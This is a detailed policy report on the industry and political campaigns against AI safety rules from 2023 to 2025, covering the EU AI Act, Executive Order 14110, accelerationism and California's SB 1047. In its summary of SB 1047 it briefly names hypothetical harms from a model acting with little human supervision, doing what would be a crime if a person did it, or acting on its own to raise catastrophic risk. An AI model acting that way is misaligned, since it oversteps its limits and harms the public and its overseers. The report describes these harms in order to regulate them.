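# Opposition to AI Safety Regulation in the United States and the European Union, 2023 to 2025

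## Background: the rules, their opponents and two kinds of backlash

Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union drew up the first broad rules for advanced artificial intelligence. Technology companies, investors, software developers and some researchers organized against many of these rules and won several of the fights. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and later postponed parts of it. In Washington, Republicans in Congress and President Donald Trump tried more than once to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

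Polls in the same years generally showed majorities in favor of safety rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and Germany, in December 2025. Respondents in all seven strongly supported regulating AI, and in every country but China they clearly preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach to be further than the European or Chinese one from what the public wants, including the public in the United States.

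Popular rules therefore kept meeting resistance. People usually call this backlash, but they use the word both for a voter revolt and for a campaign that a few companies pay for, and the two need different explanations.

### What regulators were reacting to

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most commercial AI systems performed a single task, such as ranking job applicants or recognizing faces. In November 2022 the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays, computer code and legal letters. The proposal classified AI systems by purpose, so lawmakers now had to decide how to apply it to a product with many uses.

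In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because some signatories ran companies that any rule would bind, legislators had some reason to expect industry support. But critics suspected the large companies of wanting regulation that smaller rivals could not afford.

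Many researchers disagreed with the statement. Some thought extinction far-fetched, while others worried more about present harms, such as discriminatory automated decisions, and saw talk of extinction as a distraction from them. Governments at first relied largely on promises. At summits in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities. Some legislators thought promises too weak and began writing similar duties into law.

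### Three kinds of rule

The most contested rules applied to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer would typically have to write a safety plan, assess whether its model could help someone cause a catastrophe (for instance, by making a biological weapon) and report serious incidents.

Lawmakers mostly used a compute threshold to decide which models to cover. This is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which the duties apply. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. SB 1047 covered models trained with more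 than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Under the AI Act, the extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models generally start at 10^25 operations.

Before training begins, a developer can work out how much computation it will take, and a high threshold exempts small companies. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. A small model that helps run a hospital may do more harm than a large one that writes advertising copy. Newsom raised a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047.

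A compute threshold also does not account for how a developer releases a model. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot switch off downloaded copies or see how people use them, which people concerned about misuse regard as the main danger of open weights. Open-source developers worry that they may be unable to publish a model at all if the law holds them responsible for what strangers do to it.

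Rules for high-risk uses depend on what an AI system does, regardless of its size. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, or is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Its provider must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties apply to many firms that have never trained a large model, so the companies with reason to resist them are more numerous and varied than the few developing frontier models.

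Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, was an issue only on the American side. A preemption clause determines who may impose duties on AI developers, but doesn't itself impose any. Congress can pair the clause with a national standard or pass it alone, which removes the state rules without replacing them. In the AI debate, a moratorium is a ban for a fixed number of years on states making or enforcing AI laws.

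### The opponents

Large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta had the most direct stake in frontier rules. Some supported regulation in general but opposed particular bills, as OpenAI did with SB 1047. Venture capital firms, especially Andreessen Horowitz, and the startups they fund argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on young companies. Open-source developers, many of them individuals or small teams, feared being held liable for how other people used their work.

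Accelerationists hold that faster technological progress is good and that slowing AI does more harm than good. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published by the investor Marc Andreessen in October 2023, is the best-known statement of this view. Trade associations, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, lobby for many companies at once, so a member can avoid opposing a safety bill under its own name. Some academics doubted either the risk or the proposed rules. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wanted narrower measures, such as rules against deepfake pornography, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismissed the catastrophic scenarios.

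These groups overlap a good deal. LeCun was a professor at New York University and, for most of the period, also Meta's chief AI scientist. Andreessen invested in AI companies and also held philosophical views about them.

### What political scientists mean by backlash

Counter-mobilization, the broadest of the terms, is organized action to block, weaken or reverse a policy by those who expect to lose from it. Patashnik (2023) traces it in *Countermobilization* to the policies themselves, which provoke opposition when they impose losses or overreach. SoRelle (2025) explains in a review of the book that, to mobilize, a group needs a motive, the resources to keep up a fight, and openings in the political system. The United States has many such openings, because a group that loses in one place can look for persuadable policymakers in another.

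Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, uses "backlash" for any widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change. Including attempted changes matters for AI because several of the disputed rules never took effect. Elite backlash is opposition that companies, investors, experts or officeholders start, fund and sustain without a similar shift in public opinion. In a public backlash, many ordinary people turn against a policy and show it in polls, protests, mass contact with officials or votes. Patashnik finds that most backlashes combine public pressure with elite organization.

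Ordinary lobbying differs from both kinds of backlash because it accepts the direction of a rule and seeks to change its terms. A company that asks a senator to raise a compute threshold or drop a criminal penalty is lobbying in this sense. If it wants to defeat the bill entirely, or to bar states from passing similar ones, it has joined a counter-mobilization. The distinction can be hard to apply because the same company may ask for amendments in June and a veto in September.

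SoRelle doubts that the broad definition of backlash is useful, because theories of interest groups already predict that groups facing concentrated costs will mobilize against a proposed policy to avoid losing resources. She suggests reserving the word for reactions to a loss of status. By that definition, most corporate opposition to AI rules would be ordinary interest-group politics. Accelerationists may come closer to her definition, since they defend the status of people who build technology as well as their profits.

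Karen Alter and Michael Zürn's definition of backlash, which Johanna Speyer discusses in *Backlash*, is stricter still. It requires the aim of returning to an earlier state of affairs, extraordinary goals and tactics, and a place in mainstream public debate. Speyer objects that backlash defined this way is hard to distinguish from forms of resistance that scholars had already named. But the definition does help distinguish among the AI fights, since opponents of SB 1047 wanted to keep things as they were, whereas a federal moratorium would have undone laws that states had already passed. *Climate policy backlash* (Patterson and colleagues, 2026) found that research on climate policy also uses the term inconsistently, with some scholars explaining backlash as reactionary behavior and others as interest-based counter-mobilization or normal politics. Patterson and colleagues advise against forcing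 the concept into a single form.

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on its scope, meaning who gets drawn in. If Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the quarrel changes no matter what Harry does. A side that is winning in private therefore has reason to keep outsiders away, while the losing side has reason to bring them in. He thought the surest way to contain a conflict was to leave it no arena, or no public agency with the power to act. Bare preemption would work in much the same way, because it would stop state legislatures from regulating AI without providing another arena. Trying to pass it, however, moves a local dispute into national politics, which by Schattschneider's reasoning tends to widen the conflict.

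Salience is how much attention voters give an issue and how much it affects their vote. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper defines it as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues" (quoted in the book review *Quiet politics*, 2011). An issue can have lopsided polls but low salience if most people have an opinion and few act on it. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), Culpepper compares corporate takeover rules in four countries and concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When voters are indifferent, managers can rely on their lobbyists, on seats in the working groups that draft rules, and on legislators' and reporters' deference to their expertise. Those advantages shrink when a scandal such as the collapse of Enron draws public attention to the subject.

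### Two examples from the 1970s

The seatbelt interlock is an example of public backlash. From August 1973 the federal road safety agency required new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. At first it increased belt use. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study in which 59 percent of drivers in cars with the interlock wore a belt, against 28 percent in the previous year's models, which had only a light and buzzer. But drivers hated the interlock, and many disconnected it. According to TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags*, the number and vehemence of constituents' letters impressed members of the House, who voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. Congress then forbade the agency to require either the interlock or a continuous buzzer.

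Even so, Americans had not turned against car safety rules as such. The Transportation Research Board cites a 1978 survey in which the public, by two to one, preferred the government requiring automatic crash protection to it forcing people to buckle up. Americans had rejected a machine that interfered with them every morning, and few AI safety rules affect ordinary people so directly.

The 1978 defeat of a proposed consumer protection agency, which would have represented consumers within the federal government, comes closer to elite backlash. In 1975, three-quarters of Americans approved of having the consumer activist Ralph Nader around to keep industry on its toes, according to UNC's *Lobbying America*. The Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Business Roundtable organized companies in a national campaign against the agency, using lobbying, letter-writing,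 advertising and opinion pieces. The House had passed a consumer protection bill in 1974. It rejected a later version by 227 votes to 189 on February 8, 1978 (Voteview, *95th Congress > House > Vote 747*). The next morning, the manufacturers' association told its members that "Business deserves all the credit", in a message reproduced by Common Dreams (2023).

Public opinion on the agency was less one-sided than this suggests. A White House paper (Ford Presidential Library, 1975) cites a poll, sponsored by the Chamber of Commerce, in which 75 percent of 2,000 consumers preferred improving existing agencies to creating a new one. Approving of Nader also did not necessarily mean supporting a bill. Glickman's *Consumer Protection Redux* describes the campaign as an early success for a style of politics that promoted policies favorable to large companies in language sympathetic to ordinary people,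 so it did not look like big business defending itself.

### Five tests

The literature and the two examples suggest five questions to ask of each fight over AI rules.

1. Who began the opposition, and who paid for it? Lobbying disclosures, campaign finance records and the signatures on open letters give most of the evidence. Money alone settles little, since supporters of the rules had organizations and donors too.

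2. Did mass opinion move against regulation? This takes similar questions put to comparable samples over time, and some care about who commissioned the poll, as the Chamber's survey of 1975 shows. It also helps to separate elites from everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did, although they were keener on government authority over technology firms.

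3. Did ordinary people take part? The interlock provoked a flood of mail. But business groups also organized letter-writing against the consumer agency, so a full mailbag counts for more when the writers have no employer, investor or trade group behind them.

4. Did politicians gain votes by opposing the rules? Votes need separating from donations here. A candidate who opposes regulation and collects a large sum from the industry has gained something, but not evidence that voters agree.

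5. Did opponents do better out of public view? If Culpepper is right, they should win more often in committee rooms and last-minute drafting than in open votes on a famous bill. There are exceptions. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, recalls a Swiss popular vote on an inheritance tax, in which united business associations presented the tax as a killer of small and medium-sized firms and helped to turn the public against it. Business can win a loud fight, then, when it stays united and finds a sympathetic victim to put in front.

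## The first campaigns of 2023: Europe's foundation model rules and the Biden executive order

Organized opposition to rules for advanced models formed in Brussels in the spring of 2023. The dispute was over what the AI Act should require of companies that build foundation models, then the usual name for models trained on broad data that other firms adapt to many uses. In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, had left most of these requirements for the European Commission to decide. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, proposed classing systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

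Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most intense lobbying of the year, according to *Byte by byte* (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory, which published the investigation, campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. Parliament then dropped the high-risk label. Under the position it adopted in June, developers would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

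### The executives' letter

On June 30 more than 150 executives, including the heads of Siemens and Renault, asked the EU to scale back its proposed AI Act, as Fortune (2023) reported. Their open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), predicted that high compliance costs and liability risks would drive companies and investors out of Europe. The signatories agreed that lawmakers must enforce a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before release, but they opposed writing a "rigid compliance logic" into law. They wanted the Act to state broad principles and an expert body to work out the details in dialogue with business.

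Few of the signatories built foundation models. Three were from Mistral AI, a Paris startup founded that spring, and Yann LeCun of Meta also signed, but most of the others ran companies such as Carrefour, Heineken and the chainsaw maker Stihl. Nobody signed for Aleph Alpha, the leading German developer. Not every signatory opposed binding rules. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, for example, had proposed three layers of duties for foundation models.

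The large American companies mostly lobbied in private. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained Swedish government files showing that Google and Microsoft sent position papers to member states, while Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. All three objected to disclosing copyrighted training material. In September, 15 industry associations led by CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, asked negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of foundation models, not the underlying technology.

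Industry had far more access than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held from January to autumn 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. The count does not measure how the meetings influenced officials. But Parliament, Council and Commission held their final negotiations in private, where Culpepper would expect business to do well.

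### France, Germany and Italy

The talks broke down on November 10, 2023, when the three governments opposed Parliament's approach, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Their unofficial paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card describing its model's capabilities, limits and security test results. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, the EU could create penalties after a further impact assessment. The three governments also opposed a stricter tier for the most powerful models.

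They reasoned that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the best-known version of this argument that month, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. Mensch wrote that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C programming language, even though someone could write malware in it.

One weakness of the comparison is that a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model, whereas the developer can. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university center for research on foundation models, called it myopic to put every duty on such downstream firms, which often have little power to negotiate with developers. The center also roughly estimated the cost of the disclosures it thought all developers should make, rating each one "minimal cost" or "some cost".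 It left out the cost of lawyers and could not estimate the cost of the heavier duties for the most powerful models. Even so, it reasonably asked the companies that complained about cost to say which items were expensive.

Mistral had unusual access to government for a company with 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) traces much of that access to Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become the company's adviser and main lobbyist. In 2022, while still in office, O had said that Europe needed more regulation even if that meant diverging from the United States. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another startup, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder later marveled at having said something one week and heard it in a state announcement the next. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and in its lobbying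 papers it asked the government to regulate applications instead of models.

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two startups were decisive. The timing is consistent with this, but the governments also had their own reasons. France wanted a national AI industry, and an internal memo at the German economy ministry in April 2023 recommended raising the ministry's profile in AI. Not all small companies agreed with the startups. Stanford CRFM noted that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted duties on foundation models. Most of its members would be customers of these models and had reason to want the developers to share the regulatory burden.

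### What the December compromise contained

In a 22-hour session on December 6 and 7, 2023, negotiators agreed to keep two tiers of binding duties for foundation models. They reached a deal on the whole AI Act two days later.

The lower tier covers all general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks. Commission guidelines, summarized in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, use 10^23 operations of training computation as a rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open models who publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free license are exempt from the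 first two duties, but not from the two related to copyright.

The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this threshold or designate models below it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that 10^25 was a midpoint between demands for 10^24 and 10^26. Open models are not exempt from this tier's rules. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to test their models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

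| Demand | Who pressed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not models | Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, trade associations | Lost |
| Codes of conduct in place of binding rules | France, Germany, Italy | Lost; codes help providers show that they comply |
| No stricter tier for powerful models | France, Germany, Italy | Lost |
| No penalties at first | France, Germany, Italy | Partly won; fines for model providers started a year after the duties |
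| No summary of training content | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Lost |
| No checks by independent experts | Microsoft | Won; the Act requires testing but not outside testers |
| Exempt models not yet on the market | Microsoft | Largely won; the definition leaves out models in research and development |

The companies also gained because the deal applied some of Parliament's original requirements to fewer developers. In June Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to assess risks, but the final Act requires this only for models above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Corporate Europe Observatory noted that GPT-4 was then the only model to meet it. The companies' advantage has shrunk because many newer models exceed the threshold.

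Observers disagreed about who had won. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the deal a major victory for the largest developers, while the news service Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". They were comparing the deal with different texts. The companies had removed a lot from Parliament's June text, but they had lost on the main point of the November paper, since the duties were binding and carried fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The comparison with the November paper seems to me a better test of the campaign's strength, because three of the EU's largest governments had backed that paper.

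Both startups found the final Act acceptable. Mensch called it "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was fine after improvements "on the finish line". In March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act premature, but he told Bertuzzi (2025) that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem. The EU later delayed other parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk systems.

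Two days after the deal, Mistral announced a funding round of about €385 million led by Andreessen Horowitz, which by then was also opposing the Biden administration's AI policy.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 placed duties on companies (Federal Register, 2023). That section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", roughly those powerful enough to pose a serious security risk, had to tell the government about their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

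Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

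The executive order did not require developers to get a license or pass a test, and its reporting rules gave the government no power to block a release. No publicly known model had reached the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order.

Within days of Biden's order, Andreessen Horowitz and a group of technology founders wrote to him. They argued that the order defined dual-use models too broadly and could burden small companies and open-source developers with duties meant for the largest firms. The definition mentioned models with tens of billions of parameters, a size that open developers had already reached, but the order's interim threshold excluded those models. Open-source advocates also worried that restrictions might follow, because the order required the Commerce Department to study the risks of publishing model weights. The department's July 2024 report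 advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

Republicans also attacked the order on other grounds. Some said that Biden was stretching a law meant for emergencies. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel the order and linked it to the censorship of Americans' speech. The party repeated the promise in its July 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, endorsed Trump that month, seven months after his promise, so their support cannot explain it.

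Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other actions. The reporting duty ended without a separate debate or vote. In June 2026 Trump signed an order with some similar tasks (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under that order, the government asks developers to give it up to 30 days to examine powerful new models before wider release, but participation is voluntary.

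### The accelerationist case

Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" two weeks before Biden signed his order. It runs to 5,200 words and repeats "We believe" 113 times (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen argues that economies grow through larger populations, more natural resources or better technology. He says that populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can keep raising living standards. He also argues that markets direct technology better than planners do, because no central authority knows enough to choose well for everyone.

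In Andreessen's manifesto, AI matters most because it could speed up every other field. He expects it to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He therefore argues that slowing AI down would lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". 404 Media centered its report on that line.

Andreessen's June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" deals more directly with safety. He writes that AI is mathematics and code, without the drives that evolution gave animals, so it has no reason to want to kill anyone. He adds that people who predict catastrophe cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong. He compares the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which both sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers supported. In AI, he argues, people with sincere worries give cover to large companies that want rules to keep out competitors. He also warns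 that China will take the lead if America holds back.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, set out the principles of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 with other pseudonymous authors. They drew on a theory from physics that matter tends to organize itself in ways that capture and use more energy. They saw life, markets and AI as stages of this process, and thought people should help it along instead of trying to control it from above. Some of them did not mind if intelligence eventually moved beyond biological bodies, which went much further than what most investors or software developers were defending.

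### Replies to the accelerationists

The claim about lost lives is the most serious part of the case, and even critics saw some merit in it. Axios argued in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) that Andreessen would have made a powerful argument had he stopped there. Instead, he listed "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the enemies of progress. Fortune (2023) read the manifesto more as a defense of libertarian capitalism than as an argument about technology.

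But the deaths caused by delay have to be weighed against those a rule might prevent. Suppose a rule causes a million deaths by delaying a life-saving advance for a year. If it also lowers by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, it saves eight million lives in expectation. Whether the rule is worthwhile therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, which Andreessen treats as zero. Accelerationists can fairly reply that nobody knows this probability, and that a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any restriction. The argument about delay is also stronger against a pause in development than against the rules in dispute in 2023. Reporting to the Commerce Department or publishing a model card seems unlikely to have delayed a cancer drug for long.

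Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded from a position closer to Andreessen's. In "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, he agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delay does real harm. He thought AI was different because it might surpass human intelligence, and he proposed speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. The e/acc argument from physics is also incomplete, because a tendency in nature does not by itself give anyone a reason to assist it.

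### Followers, money and "Little Tech"

Supporters of effective accelerationism gathered mainly on the social network X, where some founders and investors put "e/acc" beside their names. It had no formal membership and was never a mass movement, and many opponents of AI rules had no interest in it. The executives who signed the European letter wrote about productivity and liability, and open-source developers were mostly defending the way they worked.

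Andreessen Horowitz had far more influence than the online movement because it managed tens of billions of dollars and could pay for lobbyists. In July 2024 its founders published "The Little Tech Agenda", a more practical version of their political program. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to the established giants. The founders argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups and that large firms use regulation to protect themselves. They said the firm would support politicians of either party who sided with startups.

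Compliance often costs a small company more in proportion to its size, so the agenda's complaint was legitimate. The agenda also made a wealthy investor's interests look more sympathetic. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, and his firm held shares in OpenAI. High compute thresholds kept the frontier rules from applying directly to nearly all startups. The firm argued that rules on large models would still affect startups that built on them, especially on open ones, and was already making that case against SB 1047 in California.

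## California's SB 1047: what it required and the objections to it

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California legislature passed it at the end of August. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect. The bill changed several times before the final votes. Some widely repeated criticisms concerned clauses that lawmakers had already removed or rewritten, and some defenders described the bill as clearer or narrower than it was.

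### Which models it covered

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed covered a model if training it both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

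In *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, its analysis for a June 2024 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the bill's main threshold at roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model. The bill was therefore aimed at models that companies had not yet built.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

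### What a developer had to do

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model could cause critical harm, how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. The bill did not prescribe particular tests, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a version with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and show the full text to the state attorney general on request.

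The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under its control.

The bill would also have imposed duties on a developer before it released a model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. These duties would have covered a company that used a new model on its own code. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model or use it in these ways if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

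Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. To decide whether a company had met this standard, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so following the protocol would not have guaranteed protection in court.

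From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. They could not stop employees from taking concerns to the state or punish them for it. The same protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and it applied to warnings about models too small for the bill's other rules. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

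SB 1047 did not require developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model. The computer scientists Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig stressed this in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

### Penalties

The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach $500 million.

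SB 1047 let the attorney general seek fines only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, but it separately allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop something, without requiring that anyone had yet been hurt. Injunctions would have been difficult to get, because Californian courts generally grant them only against a threat of irreparable injury. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, overstated the bill's limit when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which corrected several errors by opponents, also overstated it by saying that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

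### Three invented developers

Suppose that computing power costs $1 million per 10^24 operations, the price at which 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million.

A startup that spent $2 million on fine-tuning an open model, enough for 2 × 10^24 operations, would have been far below both limits. It would have had no duties under the bill, such as a protocol, audit or shutdown plan, although ordinary negligence law would still have applied. If the original model was a covered one, the company that trained it would have kept its own duties. The original developer also had to answer for "derivatives", or altered copies of its model, but the bill counted fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition left out the startup's version, but the original developer could still have faced a claim that its own model had materially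 enabled a harm.

A larger firm that spends $12 million fine-tuning a covered model passes the $10 million threshold. At the assumed price, however, it buys only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half of the 3 × 10^25 required. The firm is therefore not a developer under the bill, and the company that trained the original model must also take reasonable care over the firm's version. If computing prices fell by two-thirds, the same $12 million would buy 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The firm would then have created a new covered model and would have the same legal duties as a frontier laboratory.

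Supporters often left out the second condition for transferring responsibility. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to members of Congress from the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, Gandhi wrote that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning an open model, but under the bill, spending that amount was not enough on its own.

Under SB 1047, a laboratory that spent $150 million on computing power to train a new model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have owed the full set of duties, from the protocol to the annual audit. If it broke one of them and someone was hurt, it could have been fined up to $15 million the first time and up to $45 million after that, in addition to any damages. Had computing power cost twice as much, the same $150 million would have bought 7.5 × 10^25 operations, too few for the bill to apply.

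### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener made his largest concessions on August 15, 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
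| Annual compliance document | Signed under penalty of perjury | A statement with no perjury penalty |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Deletion and shutdown of a model named as remedies | A general power to seek injunctions |
| Fine-tuning | A computing threshold alone | Also a cost above $10 million |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions |
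| Prices for access | A uniform public price list | No such rule |

These changes addressed much of what critics had written that summer. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng objected partly to the Frontier Model Division, which could charge developers fees and change the computing threshold for fine-tuning. Ng feared that lobbyists would capture its small board and that even small teams might need an auditor. After August, the bill no longer included the Division, and no agency could lower the $10 million floor.

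The Assembly committee had already removed another defect in June. An earlier version of the bill exempted a model if its developer could show, before training it, that it would lack dangerous abilities, but at that point there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the committee agreed and deleted the exemption.

Most organized opponents did not change their position. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) accepted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith but held that its basic design was wrong. The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, repeated the concerns about open-source development it had first raised in May. Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), praised the new public reporting but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill.

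### Liability for open models

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) warned in Fortune that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, which nobody can fully predict. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, expected the bill to lead large companies to stop publishing open models, which smaller firms rely on. Yann LeCun took the same view.

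Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, answered that misuse alone created no liability under the bill. The text supports him, because a developer violated the bill by failing in one of its own duties, and the definition of critical harm excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. Lessig also pointed out that a software license does not free a company from the general duty to take reasonable care when its product could cause mass casualties.

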